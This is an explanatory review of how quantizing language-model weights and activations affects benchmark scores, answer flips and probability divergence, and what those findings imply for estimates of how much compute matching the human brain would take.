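# Hidden capability loss in quantized language models and what it means for brain compute estimates

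## What quantization is, how it is scored, and why brain estimates draw on it

Quantization means representing the numbers inside a neural network with fewer bits. A trained language model normally uses 16 bits per number. People who run these models routinely cut that to 8 or 4, because the smaller copy fits on cheaper hardware, often runs faster, and usually scores almost as well as the original on common tests. Some people draw on this result when estimating what it would take to match the human brain. If a network can lose three quarters of its bits and stay about as capable, they reason, then intelligence needs little numerical precision, and a computer able to match the brain may cost less than the usual estimates suggest. This argument holds only if the test scores reflect whatever capability quantization removes.

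### Rounding a network's numbers

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Its *weights* are the numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed afterwards; a large model has many billions of them. Its *activations* are the intermediate results for a particular text, computed as each layer multiplies the previous layer's output by its own weights. To produce a new token, the model compares the current position with all earlier ones, using two lists of numbers per token and layer, the keys and the values. It stores these in the *key-value cache* to avoid computing them again. The cache grows with every token the model reads or writes, so it becomes important for long texts.

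Software can quantize any of the three. Marchisio, Dash and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Quantization Affect Multilingual LLMs?*, give the simplest recipe. For a block of weights w and a bit width N, compute a step size:

Δ = max|w| / (2^(N−1) − 1)

The computer then divides each weight by Δ and rounds the result to the nearest whole number. It stores these whole numbers, called codes, along with the block's shared Δ. Multiplying a code by Δ gives an approximation of the original weight.

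At 4 bits the denominator is 7, so the codes run from −7 to 7. Take five weights whose largest is 0.70. The step size is then 0.10, and the rounding goes as follows:

| Weight | Weight ÷ Δ | Code | Restored weight | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 7.0 | 7 | 0.70 | 0.00 |
| −0.32 | −3.2 | −3 | −0.30 | +0.02 |
| 0.16 | 1.6 | 2 | 0.20 | +0.04 |
| 0.04 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.00 | −0.04 |
| −0.51 | −5.1 | −5 | −0.50 | +0.01 |

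No error can exceed half a step, which is 0.05 here. (At 8 bits the denominator is 127, so the bound falls below 0.003.) The relative error is uneven, though, since the smallest weight rounds to zero and 0.16 grows by a quarter. The step size depends entirely on the largest weight. If that weight were 2.10 instead of 0.70, Δ would triple, and the unchanged weights 0.16 and −0.51 would come back as 0.30 and −0.60. Practitioners therefore compute a separate Δ for each column of a weight matrix or, at 4 bits, for each small group of weights, commonly 128.

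In *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2025) use a variant that sets the step to the distance between the smallest and largest values divided by 2^b − 1, where b is the bit width. An offset places the smallest value at code 0, so no codes are wasted on values outside the weights' range. For the five weights above, this reduces the step from 0.10 to about 0.08.

The savings from rounding depend on which numbers are rounded. In *weight-only quantization*, the software stores the weights in few bits and converts them back to 16 bits just before multiplying, so the multiplications are still done in 16 bits. This is usually labeled W4A16 when the weights have 4 bits and the activations 16. A model with 70 billion weights then shrinks from 140 gigabytes to a little over 35. It often runs faster too, because a chip that generates text one token at a time spends much of its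 time fetching weights from memory.

*Weight-and-activation quantization*, as in W8A8 or W4A4, rounds both the weights and the activations. The chip can then multiply two low-bit numbers directly and apply the step sizes to the result, which on modern graphics processors (GPUs) raises throughput by up to a factor of two, according to Marchisio and colleagues. Activations are harder to quantize well than weights because they change with every input. The software must either fix their step sizes beforehand from sample text, which tends to reduce accuracy, or recompute them on the fly. Activations also tend to include a few very large values, which stretch the step size and make the rounding of nearby values coarser, as the 2.10 did in the example above. Quantizing the key-value cache is a separate choice, useful mainly for long texts, where reading the cache takes up much of the memory traffic.

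Rounding can happen after training or during it. Most studies of language models use *post-training quantization*, which rounds a finished model with little or no further training. *Quantization-aware training* exposes the model to the rounding while it is still learning, so the weights can adjust to values that still work when rounded. Post-training quantization dominates in practice because quantization-aware training requires a training run, and training large models below 16 bits is difficult.

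### Methods and formats

Plain rounding to the nearest code works tolerably at 8 bits. At 4 bits and below, more careful methods do better, and so do number formats whose levels are not evenly spaced. Six names come up constantly:

| Name | Kind | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| GPTQ | Method for rounding weights | Rounds weights in sequence and adjusts those still to come so as to cancel the error, guided by sample text |
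| AWQ | Method for rounding weights | Uses sample text to find the weights that meet the largest activations, and rescales them so that rounding hurts them less |
| NF4 | 4-bit format | Places its 16 levels according to a bell curve, so that they crowd together near zero, where most weights lie |
| FP8 | 8-bit floating-point format | Divides 8 bits between a sign, an exponent and a mantissa; the common E4M3 layout has 4 exponent bits and 3 mantissa bits |
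| MXFP4 | 4-bit floating-point format | Gives each block of 32 numbers one shared scale, which must be a power of two |
| NVFP4 | 4-bit floating-point format | Gives each block of 16 numbers one shared FP8 scale, plus a 32-bit scale for the whole array |

A floating-point number works like scientific notation, with a mantissa that holds the digits and an exponent that sets the size. Four bits leave little room for either. *SharQ* (2026) lists the nonzero magnitudes available in both MXFP4 and NVFP4 as 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. Any other magnitude has to come from multiplying one of these by the scale. The available values are closer together near zero than at the top. If the scale maps the largest of the five example weights to 6, then 0.04 comes back as about 0.06 instead of 0, but −0.51 comes back as −0.47, which is less accurate than before.

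MXFP4 is an open industry standard, and NVFP4 is Nvidia's own format. *UE5M3 FP4 Block Scaling for Stable Language Model Pretraining* (2026) explains that MXFP4's scales cover a very wide range in coarse steps, while NVFP4's cover a narrower range in fine steps. Both "4-bit" formats take up slightly more than 4 bits per number because the scales must be stored too. *Golden Ruler* (2026) puts the totals at 4.25 bits for MXFP4 and 4.5 for NVFP4.

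To handle large activation values, SmoothQuant shifts part of their size into the weights before rounding, and QuaRot applies a mathematical rotation so that no single value is much larger than the rest. Files in the GGUF format, which people use to run models on their own computers, have labels such as Q4_K_M or Q2_K, where the digit is the nominal number of bits per weight.

### Perplexity and the standard benchmarks

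Someone who has just quantized a model wants to know quickly whether it still works. The usual first check is perplexity. Give the model a text of T tokens, note the probability p that it assigned to each token that actually came next, and compute:

perplexity = exp( −(1/T) · Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) )

Lower perplexity is better. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 1 would score 1, and a model that always split its probability evenly among twelve tokens, including the right one, would score 12. *Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026), a study of compressed models on financial tasks, attributes the measure's popularity to its convenience, since it requires only text and no labelled questions. The text is very often WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and the passages can be short. *Broken on Arrival* (2026), which examined quantized models in public download libraries,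 used 20 chunks of 512 tokens, each roughly a page. On these, a common 4-bit version of the small coding model Qwen2.5-Coder-3B scored 12.1, compared with 11.5 for the original, and a common 4-bit version of phi3.5-mini scored 7.2, compared with 6.9.

Those increases of about 5% may not be harmless, because perplexity is an average and quite different kinds of damage can produce the same average. A 5% increase can mean that the model gives every token about 5% less probability than before. It can also mean that 99 tokens in 100 are unchanged while the probability of the hundredth has dropped from 0.5 to 0.005, which raises perplexity by 4.7%. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) points out that common tokens dominate the average in ordinary text, so a loss confined to rare words barely changes it. Perplexity also doesn't show which abilities have suffered. In *Damage Predicts Recovery*, it ranked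 the compressed models correctly for classification tasks but incorrectly for questions involving numbers. A model compressed with GPTQ had better perplexity than one compressed with AWQ but did worse on every numerical test.

The benchmarks that papers on quantization usually report have short inputs, require little or no writing, and are mostly in English. MMLU consists of four-option exam questions from 57 subjects, and HellaSwag gives the opening of an everyday scene with four possible continuations. Inputs run from a sentence or two to perhaps a page when the tester includes worked examples. The model often writes nothing, because the testing software compares the probabilities it gives to the four options and takes the highest as its answer. Tests that do require writing, such as the school arithmetic problems of GSM8K, need only a few lines. Marchisio and colleagues remark that work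 on quantization is largely limited to English.

Multiple-choice scores can miss damage caused by quantization. If rounding lowers the probability a model gives the right option from 0.9 to 0.4, and the other three options get 0.2 each, the answer still counts as correct. A score that is already near 25%, the rate expected from guessing, also has little room to fall. And because the model gives only one short answer, an early error can't carry through a long series of later steps.

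### From low-bit networks to the brain

Estimates of the brain's computing power come from a different literature. People who try to forecast when machines will match human abilities want to know, among other things, how large a computer that would require. The standard unit is FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second, where an operation is a single calculation such as an addition or multiplication.

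*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) is the usual reference for brain compute estimates. The report, written for the funder Open Philanthropy, drew on conversations with more than 30 experts and considers four approaches. One scales up from a part of the brain, such as the retina, whose work computers can already approximate. Another starts from the brain's energy consumption, and a third from its internal communication. Carlsmith puts most weight on the fourth, the *mechanistic method*, which estimates how much computation it would take to model the brain's own signalling.

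The core of that method is a multiplication, which Carlsmith (2020) summarizes in the companion post *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*. The brain has roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the junctions through which nerve cells signal to one another. Nerve cells fire perhaps 0.1 to 1 times per second on average, which makes 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals through synapses each second. If the effect of each signal takes 1 to 100 operations, the total is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. The estimate separately allows 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s for determining whether each of the roughly 10¹¹ nerve cells fires, which gives the same range.

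Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to perform tasks as well as the brain does, given the right software, and puts the chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is necessary at under 10%. He cautions that these numbers are tentative. They estimate how much compute would be enough to run a brain-like system, which may be more than the minimum needed. They don't cover training, memory or the speed of memory access.

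A figure in FLOP/s does not specify how many bits each operation handles. A standard operation uses 32 bits, and a half-precision operation uses 16. Carlsmith guesses that 8 would be adequate. He bases this on neuroscience rather than on quantized networks, citing one estimate that the voltage across a nerve cell's membrane has 6 to 7 bits of resolution and another that there are at least 4.7 bits of information at each synapse.

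Jacob Cannell's essay *Brain Efficiency* argues that the brain operates close to the physical limits on energy use, an argument that requires an estimate of synaptic precision. Cannell estimates 8 bits for the more precise synapses, based partly on measurements of real synapses and partly on deep-learning research. He reads that research as showing that networks need around 5 to 8 bits per parameter to learn and can work with far fewer once trained. He also compares the brain's operations with what a GPU can deliver in low-bit integer arithmetic.

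In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Steven Byrnes (2023) reaches an upper bound of 10¹⁴ FLOP/s that does not account for numerical precision. He brings up quantization when discussing memory, guessing that GPT-3 would shrink from 700 gigabytes to 100, by quantization or other means, with only minor loss. One commenter on the essay counts every synapse as an 8-bit multiply-and-add a thousand times a second, which gives 6.8 × 10¹⁶ operations per second, or the rated speed of 17 Nvidia H100 data-centre chips.

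These writers differ in how much they rest on quantized networks, and none of them sets the reasoning out in full. Spelled out, it has three steps:

1. Networks with 8-bit or even 4-bit numbers keep nearly the same perplexity and benchmark scores as their full-precision originals.
2. So the intelligence in such networks needs only a few bits per operation.
3. So a machine can meet a brain estimate in FLOP/s with the same number of low-bit operations, which are cheaper than the 16-bit or 32-bit operations that the estimate seems to call for.

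The first step, about scores, has solid support at moderate settings. For example, Liu and colleagues found W8A8 and W4A16 close to lossless even on reasoning models. Results for weight-only quantization bear only indirectly on the third step, which is about the resources arithmetic requires, because a W4A16 model still multiplies in 16 bits.

Hidden losses would weaken the second step, which uses a test score to represent everything the network can do. This assumes that untested abilities survive rounding about as well as tested ones. Suppose a 4-bit copy keeps its MMLU score but can no longer recall obscure facts or follow a long document. The first step would still be true of that copy, but the second would not follow, because some of the missing bits were needed for abilities that nobody had measured. The precision discount in the third step would have to shrink accordingly.

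## Broad benchmark surveys that find little loss

Broad surveys are the best evidence that networks tolerate low precision, and the main basis for the claim that they keep their scores at 8 or even 4 bits. In these surveys, researchers quantize many models in several ways and run every copy through the same tests. At 8 bits, the average loss is close to zero. At 4 bits, it is usually a point or two out of a hundred, and less for large models.

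### Average losses at 8 and 4 bits

In *"Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death"?*, an early large-scale survey, Kurtić, Marques and colleagues (2024) ran more than 500,000 evaluations on Meta's Llama-3.1 models, which have 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters (roughly, weights). They compared each 16-bit original with two W8A8 copies, one in FP8 and one in 8-bit integers, and with a W4A16 copy made with GPTQ. Their main tests came from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public collection that includes MMLU, HellaSwag and GSM8K. The 8-bit copies kept 99.75% of the originals' scores on average, and the 4-bit copies kept 99.36%. On a harder second version of the leaderboard, every copy kept at least 96%. The 4-bit copies also kept 98.9% on coding tests, and results on reasoning models were similar except for the smallest.

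Lee, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Trade-Offs*, covered a wider range of sizes, applying GPTQ, AWQ, SmoothQuant and FP8 to 12 models with between 1 and 405 billion parameters. They tested the quantized models on 13 datasets. Twelve of these make up the two versions of the leaderboard, and in the thirteenth, MT-Bench, GPT-4 grades the model's side of a conversation. Kurt (2026), in *Which Quantization Should I Use?*, focused on a single model and ran five tests on 13 GGUF formats of it. The table gives average scores, with a range where a survey tried several methods or formats. Each row uses its own set of tests, so scores can be compared only within a row.

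| Survey | Model | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Llama-3.2-1B | 47.8 | 47.5–47.7 | 37.7–42.1 | |
| Lee and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B | 61.5 | 61.1 | 59.6–59.8 | |
| Lee and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 69.2 | 69.4 | 66.9–68.0 | |
| Lee and colleagues | Llama-3.1-70B | 78.8 | 78.2–78.8 | 78.5–78.7 | |
| Kurtić and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 74.1 | 73.6–74.3 | 73.1 | |
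| Kurtić and colleagues | Llama-3.1-405B | 86.8 | 86.2–86.9 | 86.8 | |
| Kurt | Llama-3.1-8B | 69.5 | 69.4 | 68.0–69.2 | 65.5–68.8 |

At 8 bits no model in the table loses more than about 0.6 points. At 4 bits larger models lose less. The loss is 6 to 10 points for the 1-billion-parameter model, 1 to 2 for the middle sizes, and almost nothing for the largest. If the trend continued, a network with as many connections as the brain would lose nothing measurable at 4 bits, which is the reading most favorable to a precision discount. But Llama-3.3-70B, a later model of the same size as Llama-3.1-70B, fits the trend less well. It lost 0.7 to 0.8 points at 4 bits on the same tests and 1.1 to 2.3 on the harder leaderboard.

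Some of the larger losses in this literature come from poor quantization, so they are weak evidence about low precision itself. Lee and colleagues report that the 405-billion-parameter model lost 12 points on the harder leaderboard under SmoothQuant. Kurtić and colleagues examined an earlier version of that work, in which 8-bit integers scored 10 points below FP8 at this size, and reduced the gap to 0.7 points with more careful tuning. The baseline is also somewhat uncertain, because Lee and colleagues write that they did not measure the original model, although their tables give 16-bit scores for it.

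The 4-bit results in the table are all for weight-only quantization. Low-precision arithmetic also requires low-bit activations, which make accuracy loss more likely. *Benchmarking Post-Training Quantization of Large Language Models under Microscaling Floating Point Formats* (2026) finds that 8-bit weights and activations (W8A8) are generally safe, but that plain rounding to 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations causes a noticeable loss. Better methods recover much of this loss, raising one 7-billion-parameter model from 95.4% to 98.6% of its original accuracy. The choice of method matters even more when weights and activations are both 4-bit. There is therefore strong evidence for 8-bit arithmetic, but the evidence for 4 bits mostly concerns storage.

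### Below 4 bits

Accuracy already declines unevenly in Kurt's 3-bit formats. In the most compressed one, accuracy on GSM8K's arithmetic problems fell from 77.6% to 68.3%, while accuracy on HellaSwag fell by less than a percentage point.

In *K-Quantization and its Impact on Output Performance*, Davidsson and Nugues (2026) tested eight models from the Llama, Gemma, Phi and Mistral families at precisions down to 2 bits. They used MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question; CRUXEval, a set of questions about the behavior of short Python functions; and MuSR, a set of questions about stories of roughly 1,000 words. They used the 8-bit copies as the baseline because they lacked the computing power to run the originals. That probably makes little difference, because Kurt's 8-bit copy scored within 0.1 points of the 16-bit model.

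They summarize each copy by the geometric mean of its three scores. Averaged over the models tested at each width, this mean falls by 0.4 points at 4 bits, rises by 0.6 at 3 bits, and falls by 8.5 at 2 bits. The 2-bit results vary widely between models. Gemma 2 9B lost 1.9 points, Llama 3 8B lost 9.1, and Phi-3 Medium fell from 31.9 to 0.8, while Mistral 7B gained 1.5.

These bit widths are also nominal. The "2-bit" file of Llama 3 8B is 3.2 gigabytes, or 3.2 bits per weight, and the "4-bit" file is 5.0 gigabytes, or 5 bits per weight. The extra bits come from the scales and from storing the more sensitive weights at higher precision. A reader who takes "2-bit models retain acceptable accuracy" literally will overestimate by about one bit per weight how much precision the models can lose.

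*Beyond 4 bits* (2026) reports that at a true 2 bits, standard rounding methods fall to about 29% on question answering, the score expected from guessing. A more elaborate method, which replaces small groups of weights with entries from a shared table, keeps about 90% of the original accuracy, with similar losses for Phi-4-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and a Qwen3 model. But when the same 2-bit models had to write out their answers, Phi-4-mini kept only 51% of its original performance and Llama-3.1-8B 62%, while the Qwen3 model kept all of it.

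### More parameters or more bits

Someone with a fixed amount of memory can fill it with a small model at 16 bits or a larger one at 4. Tim Dettmers and Luke Zettlemoyer studied this choice systematically in 2022 and found 4 bits to be the best width, as *Variable Bit-width Quantization* (2026) recounts. Lee and colleagues' scores for two small Llama-3.2 models show the size of the effect:

| Model | Weights × bits | Storage | Leaderboard average | GSM8K | MMLU | IFEval |
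|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B at 16 bits | 16 billion bits | 2 GB | 47.81 | 33.36 | 45.44 | 41.61 |
| 3B at 4 bits (GPTQ) | 12 billion bits | 1.5 GB | 59.64 | 60.20 | 57.90 | 52.81 |
| 3B at 16 bits | 48 billion bits | 6 GB | 61.45 | 64.52 | 59.59 | 53.56 |

(Storage here is parameters times bits, excluding the scales.) Moving from 1 to 3 billion parameters at 16 bits adds 13.6 points. Quantizing the larger model to 4 bits lowers its score by 1.8 points and its storage by three quarters. The 4-bit model is smaller than the 16-bit 1-billion-parameter model and scores nearly 12 points higher. So for a given amount of memory, additional weights add more capability than the last 12 bits of each weight.

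The same pattern appears in newer models and other kinds of work. In *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026), a 4-bit Qwen 3.5 model with 9 billion parameters solved 80.0% of the tasks using about 6.5 gigabytes, while the 16-bit original solved 81.3%. The 4-bit version also solved more tasks than the 16-bit model with 4 billion parameters, and was smaller and faster. In reasoning models, the key-value cache leaves less memory for the weights. *Not All Bits Are Equal* (2025) still favors a larger model when memory is tight. In one comparison, a 4-bit model with 4 billion parameters and room for 10,000 tokens did better than an 8-bit model with 1.7 billion parameters and room for 18,000.

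The larger model's advantage nearly disappears at very low widths. In Davidsson and Nugues's results, Gemma 2 27B at a nominal 2 bits takes up 10.4 gigabytes and averages 42.9, while Gemma 2 9B at 8 bits takes up 9.8 gigabytes and averages 41.7. On MMLU-Pro the larger model is 2 points behind. Training with the rounding in place lowers the width at which this happens. *1-Bit Wonder* (2026) finds that the best width for an 8-gigabyte budget is 2 bits or 1, depending on the format, and *Compute-Optimal Quantization-Aware Training* (2025) finds that the best width falls as training compute grows.

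The 4-bit model does better in these comparisons because it has three times as many weights, and it also performs roughly three times as many multiplications per token, in 16-bit arithmetic. A precision discount holds the number of operations fixed, so the relevant comparison is between the second and third rows of the table, which show the same model at two bit widths. The model does 1.8 points worse at the lower width, where it has no extra parameters to make up for the loss.

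### Weak spots in the surveys' own results

Lee and colleagues single out two weaknesses of quantized models: following instructions and avoiding falsehoods. They measure the first with IFEval, which uses instructions that a program can check the model followed, and the second with TruthfulQA, which asks questions that invite common misconceptions. In their example, the 4-bit Llama-2-13B beats the 16-bit Llama-2-7B on most tests but not on these two.

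Quantization only partly explains why the 4-bit versions of the 13-billion-parameter model scored below the smaller model on TruthfulQA. The original 13-billion-parameter model scored 44.0, already below the smaller model's 45.3. AWQ lowered its score by another 0.3 points and GPTQ by 2.2. On IFEval, the original led the smaller model 37.5 to 35.3, but both 4-bit versions fell to about 33, so quantization reversed the order.

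The general effect of quantization on instruction-following is less certain, because three surveys of the same model, Llama-3.1-8B, disagree. At 4 bits, Lee and colleagues measured losses of 2.1 to 5.3 points, Kurtić and colleagues measured a loss of 1.5, and Kurt measured anything from a loss of 1.5 to a gain of 1.3 across four formats. The unquantized model scored about 78 in the Kurtić and Kurt surveys but only 50 in Lee's, which suggests that Lee and colleagues prompted or scored it differently. That difference may partly explain their larger losses.

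The MT-Bench results add little evidence. Quantized models' scores fell most on coding and STEM questions and rose about a point on reasoning, but when Lee and colleagues checked GPT-4's grading by hand, they found that the grading favored concise answers and had marked a wrong answer as correct.

*UNICOMP* (von Rad, Cao and Geiger, 2026) gives clearer evidence of uneven damage. It compares quantization with two other ways of shrinking models on more than 40 datasets, and expresses each result as a percentage of the original model's score. At 4 bits, Llama-3.1-8B kept at least 99.8% of its score on knowledge tests such as MMLU, but only 87% with AWQ and 81% with GPTQ on mathematics and science problems that require several steps. Qwen-2.5-7B kept 95% with AWQ and 99% with GPTQ on the same problems. Averaging percentages makes the Llama loss look somewhat worse than it is, because it gives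 full weight to a test on which the original scored only 30%. Still, the 95% confidence intervals for both Llama copies lie entirely below 100%. On instruction-following, the GPTQ copy kept 89%, but that result is based on 300 prompts and its interval, 66% to 113%, includes 100%.

Von Rad and colleagues also looked at safety, fairness and privacy, and found that how well a compressed model kept its abilities did not predict how well it kept any of the three. GPTQ lowered Llama's resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around its refusals) from 87% to 37%, but the evidence on safety is the weakest because the automatic judge agreed with human raters on only 8 of 13 jailbreak answers.

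Quantization can lower scores on specialized tests more than it lowers the average on general ones. *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026) tested five models on four medical benchmarks and found negligible loss with GPTQ at 8 bits but substantial loss at 4 bits, which varied by model. The sample text used to guide the rounding came from Wikipedia. Kurtić and colleagues found that 4-bit GPTQ is sensitive to the choice of sample text, so better text might have prevented some of the loss.

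### Averages and the choice of tests

A survey of this kind estimates the average loss on its tasks, and even that estimate is less exact than the decimals imply. For example, GSM8K has 1,319 questions, and the 95% interval around Llama-3.1-8B's score of 76.8 in *UNICOMP* runs from 74.4 to 79.0. Kadvani, Faujdar and Tallam (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Until It Isn't*, collected published results for models with 9 to 20 billion parameters and concluded that many of the reported accuracy differences are within sampling noise. A small reported loss may therefore be due to chance, and a survey may miss a real loss of a point or two.

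Averaging can also hide large changes in individual scores. In Davidsson and Nugues's results, Llama 3 8B fell 6 points on MMLU-Pro between 8 bits and 4, from 38.3 to 32.3, but gained 5.4 on CRUXEval, so the combined mean fell only from 35.5 to 35.1. The 6-bit and 3-bit copies also scored close to 32.5 on MMLU-Pro, so the 8-bit score may be an outlier and the loss partly due to chance in that run.

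The choice of tests is a more serious limitation. When Kurtić and colleagues compared AWQ with GPTQ on the 8-billion-parameter Llama, the two differed by 0.2 points on the leaderboards but by 2.9 on open-ended tasks such as chat and coding. Von Rad and colleagues suspect that this is systematic, because developers check their quantization methods on MMLU and similar tests and keep the ones that preserve those scores. The surveys also leave out whole areas of ability. Kurtić and colleagues did not test languages other than English, and the knowledge score that stays above 99% in *UNICOMP* comes entirely from multiple-choice tests, which include the right answer among the options.

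## Comparing the two models answer by answer

A benchmark average records how many questions a model got right, but not which ones. Researchers who compare the original and quantized models' answers question by question find much more change than the averages show. At 4 bits, several answers in a hundred typically differ even when the score moves by a point or less. Most of these changes are on questions where the original model already had low confidence, so much of the hidden change is answers switching between right and wrong in both directions, with little effect on the score. Some quantized models also have a real net loss of correct answers.

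### How an average hides change

Suppose a model answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly. After quantization, 35 of its right answers become wrong and 35 of its wrong answers become right:

| | Quantized copy right | Quantized copy wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original right | 665 | 35 | 700 |
| Original wrong | 35 | 265 | 300 |
| Total | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |

Both models score 70%, but 70 answers have changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Each change is a *flip*, so the flip rate is 7%.

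Rababah, Qamar and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Equivalency*, use a related measure, *correctness agreement*, the share of questions that both models get right. It is 66.5% here. They prove that if both models have accuracy α, correctness agreement can lie anywhere between max(0, 2α − 1) and α, so equal scores constrain it only loosely. At 70% accuracy the range is 40% to 70%. At the bottom of that range, all 300 wrong answers would become right and 300 right answers would become wrong, a flip rate of 60% with no change in the score.

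A large loss on a few tokens may barely change perplexity, and gains on other tokens can cancel that change completely. If the natural log-probability of 1% of tokens falls by 1, each of those tokens becomes e ≈ 2.7 times less likely, but perplexity rises by only about 1%. If the log-probability of another 1% of tokens rises by 1, perplexity does not change.

### How many answers change

Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) introduced flips as a measure of quantization damage in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*. On seven tests, including MMLU and HellaSwag, they compared 16-bit chat models from the Llama 2 and Yi families (6 to 70 billion parameters) with copies made by six quantization schemes. Most scores stayed within a point of the original and nearly all within two, but flip rates reached 13.6%.

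The copy with that maximum, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 under SmoothQuant, also lost 2.4 points on MMLU, so it is not a clear case of preserved accuracy. A better example is the 4-bit GPTQ copy of the 13-billion-parameter model, which lost only 0.14 points on MMLU while 6.5% of its answers flipped. Larger models generally flipped less, and 8-bit GPTQ, which rounds only the weights, flipped at most 1.5% of answers on any test. Counting changes from one wrong answer to another, which these figures leave out, would raise the MMLU rates by roughly 40%.

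Newer models show the same pattern at 8 bits, on a smaller scale. *Chinese Decision* (2026) describes three small models that choose from fixed lists of options and compares each with its 8-bit copy on 307,900 decisions. Accuracy changed by at most 0.018 points, but for each model between 948 and 1,240 answers went from right to wrong, and a number in the same range went from wrong to right.

Rababah and colleagues tested four models at precisions from 8 bits down to 2. For Llama-3.2-3B on ARC, a set of school science questions, correctness agreement with the original was 57.3% at both 8 and 4 bits, 55.2% at 3 bits and 50.2% at 2. The downward trend is informative, but the percentages themselves are probably unreliable, because the same model's ARC accuracy falls from 74.1% to 62.8% between the original and the 8-bit copy and its perplexity rises by a quarter, while other studies find almost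 no loss at 8 bits. The most likely explanation is that the team scored the originals differently. They also infer a flip rate of 31.8% for Mistral-7B by subtracting its agreement from 100%, which counts questions that both models got wrong as flips. Their accuracy figures imply a rate of 15.4%.

### Why gains nearly match losses

Dutta and colleagues explain the near-balance between right answers lost and wrong answers fixed with the *top margin*, the gap between the probabilities of a model's two most likely options. Rounding disturbs all the probabilities a little, so it mostly changes answers with a small top margin, and these are more often wrong to begin with. On MMLU, the average top margin of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 was 0.76 on questions it got right and 0.43 on those it got wrong. If rounding changed answers at random, the score should fall, because a model that gets most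 questions right has more right answers to lose than wrong ones to fix, and on a four-option test three of the options are wrong.

In its test of a common 4-bit scheme, from the bitsandbytes library, the original model gets 632 of every 1,000 questions right and 368 wrong. Rounding changes 5.0% of the right answers, or 32, and 13.2% of the wrong ones, or 49. Judging by the published flip rate, about 24 of those 49 become right. That is about half, compared with the third expected from a random choice among the other three options, because the option the original ranked second is often the right one. The rounded copy therefore loses 32 right answers and gains about 24, so its score falls by 0.8 percentage points.

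The gains and losses from flips only roughly balance, and the net effect is a loss. All fifteen of the 4-bit chat models that Dutta and colleagues tested on MMLU scored below their originals, by 0.1 to 2.1 points. Near-ties explain why so many flips lower the score so little. Suppose a model is well calibrated, meaning that options it gives a 40% probability are right about 40% of the time. If rounding moves its choice from an option at 42% to one at 38%, its chance of being right falls by 4 percentage points. A move from 80% to 15% would lower it by 65 points.

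### Measuring the distance between two models

Counting flips requires questions with known answers. KL divergence compares the two models' probabilities directly, so it works on any text. For a single token it is

KL = Σ p · log(p / q),

where p is the probability that the original gives each possible token and q is the quantized copy's. It is zero when the two agree exactly, and researchers average it over many tokens. *Total variation*, which *Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) uses to judge quantized models, is half the sum of the absolute differences between p and q. It gives the share of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other.

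Two invented questions with three options each show how these measures relate to changed answers:

| Original (A, B, C) | Quantized (A, B, C) | KL divergence | Total variation | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.40, 0.10 | 0.42, 0.48, 0.10 | 0.014 | 0.08 | Changes from A to B |
| 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.82, 0.13, 0.05 | 0.036 | 0.08 | Stays A |

The same amount of probability moves in both cases, but only the unsure answer changes, even though its KL divergence is smaller. Such differences largely average out over a whole test. Across the models and quantization schemes that Dutta and colleagues tested on MMLU, KL divergence and flips had a rank correlation of 0.98.

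They also argue that perplexity doesn't capture this kind of distance, because increases and decreases in the log-probabilities of individual tokens cancel in the average. On WikiText, these changes were roughly symmetric around zero. When they added random noise to the log-probabilities of a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, perplexity stayed at 5.70, but the share of tokens that the model would have predicted correctly fell from 61.3% to 58.2% with mild noise and to 21.5% with heavy noise.

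Dutta and colleagues offer the noise illustration only as an analogy, and it exaggerates the problem. Perplexity can stay exactly constant only if the noisy probabilities no longer sum to 1, and a real model's always do. On text sampled from the original model, quantization lowers the average log-probability by exactly the KL divergence, so any change to the model's probabilities lowers it. Real text differs from what the model would write, so gains can offset losses there, but only up to a limit.

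In *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, Felicio (2026) compared 19 models with 802 compressed or otherwise disturbed copies of them, and measured the share of positions in a text where the most likely next token changed, whether or not either token was correct. This share was typically 1.05 times the total variation, and it grew roughly as the square root of KL divergence. This is because a small disturbance of size ε shifts the gap between the two leading tokens in proportion to ε, while KL divergence grows with ε². Cutting the divergence to a quarter therefore only halves the number of changed tokens. At a divergence of 0.1 nats, about the median for plain 4-bit rounding in these experiments, roughly one token in seven changes on ordinary text.

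Felicio's data also support the noise analogy. When the two leading tokens were close, compression narrowed the gap between them about half the time (50.4% in the median copy) and widened it the rest of the time.

None of these distances shows whether the changes do harm. Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Is Not Direction*, separate the two questions with an exact formula. If V answers flip out of N, and a fraction f of the flips are improvements, then

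score of copy = score of original + V · (2f − 1) / N.

In the example of 1,000 questions, V is 70 and f is 0.5, so the second term is zero. Nikolić and colleagues measured both parts on 28 quantized copies of a Qwen3.6 model and 41 of Devstral Small 2, a coding model. Among the copies closest to the originals, those with higher KL divergence tended to have more flips (rank correlations of 0.94 and 0.55) but not reliably lower scores (0.00 and −0.24). Among the more heavily damaged copies, those with higher KL divergence tended to have clearly lower scores (−0.80 and −0.94).

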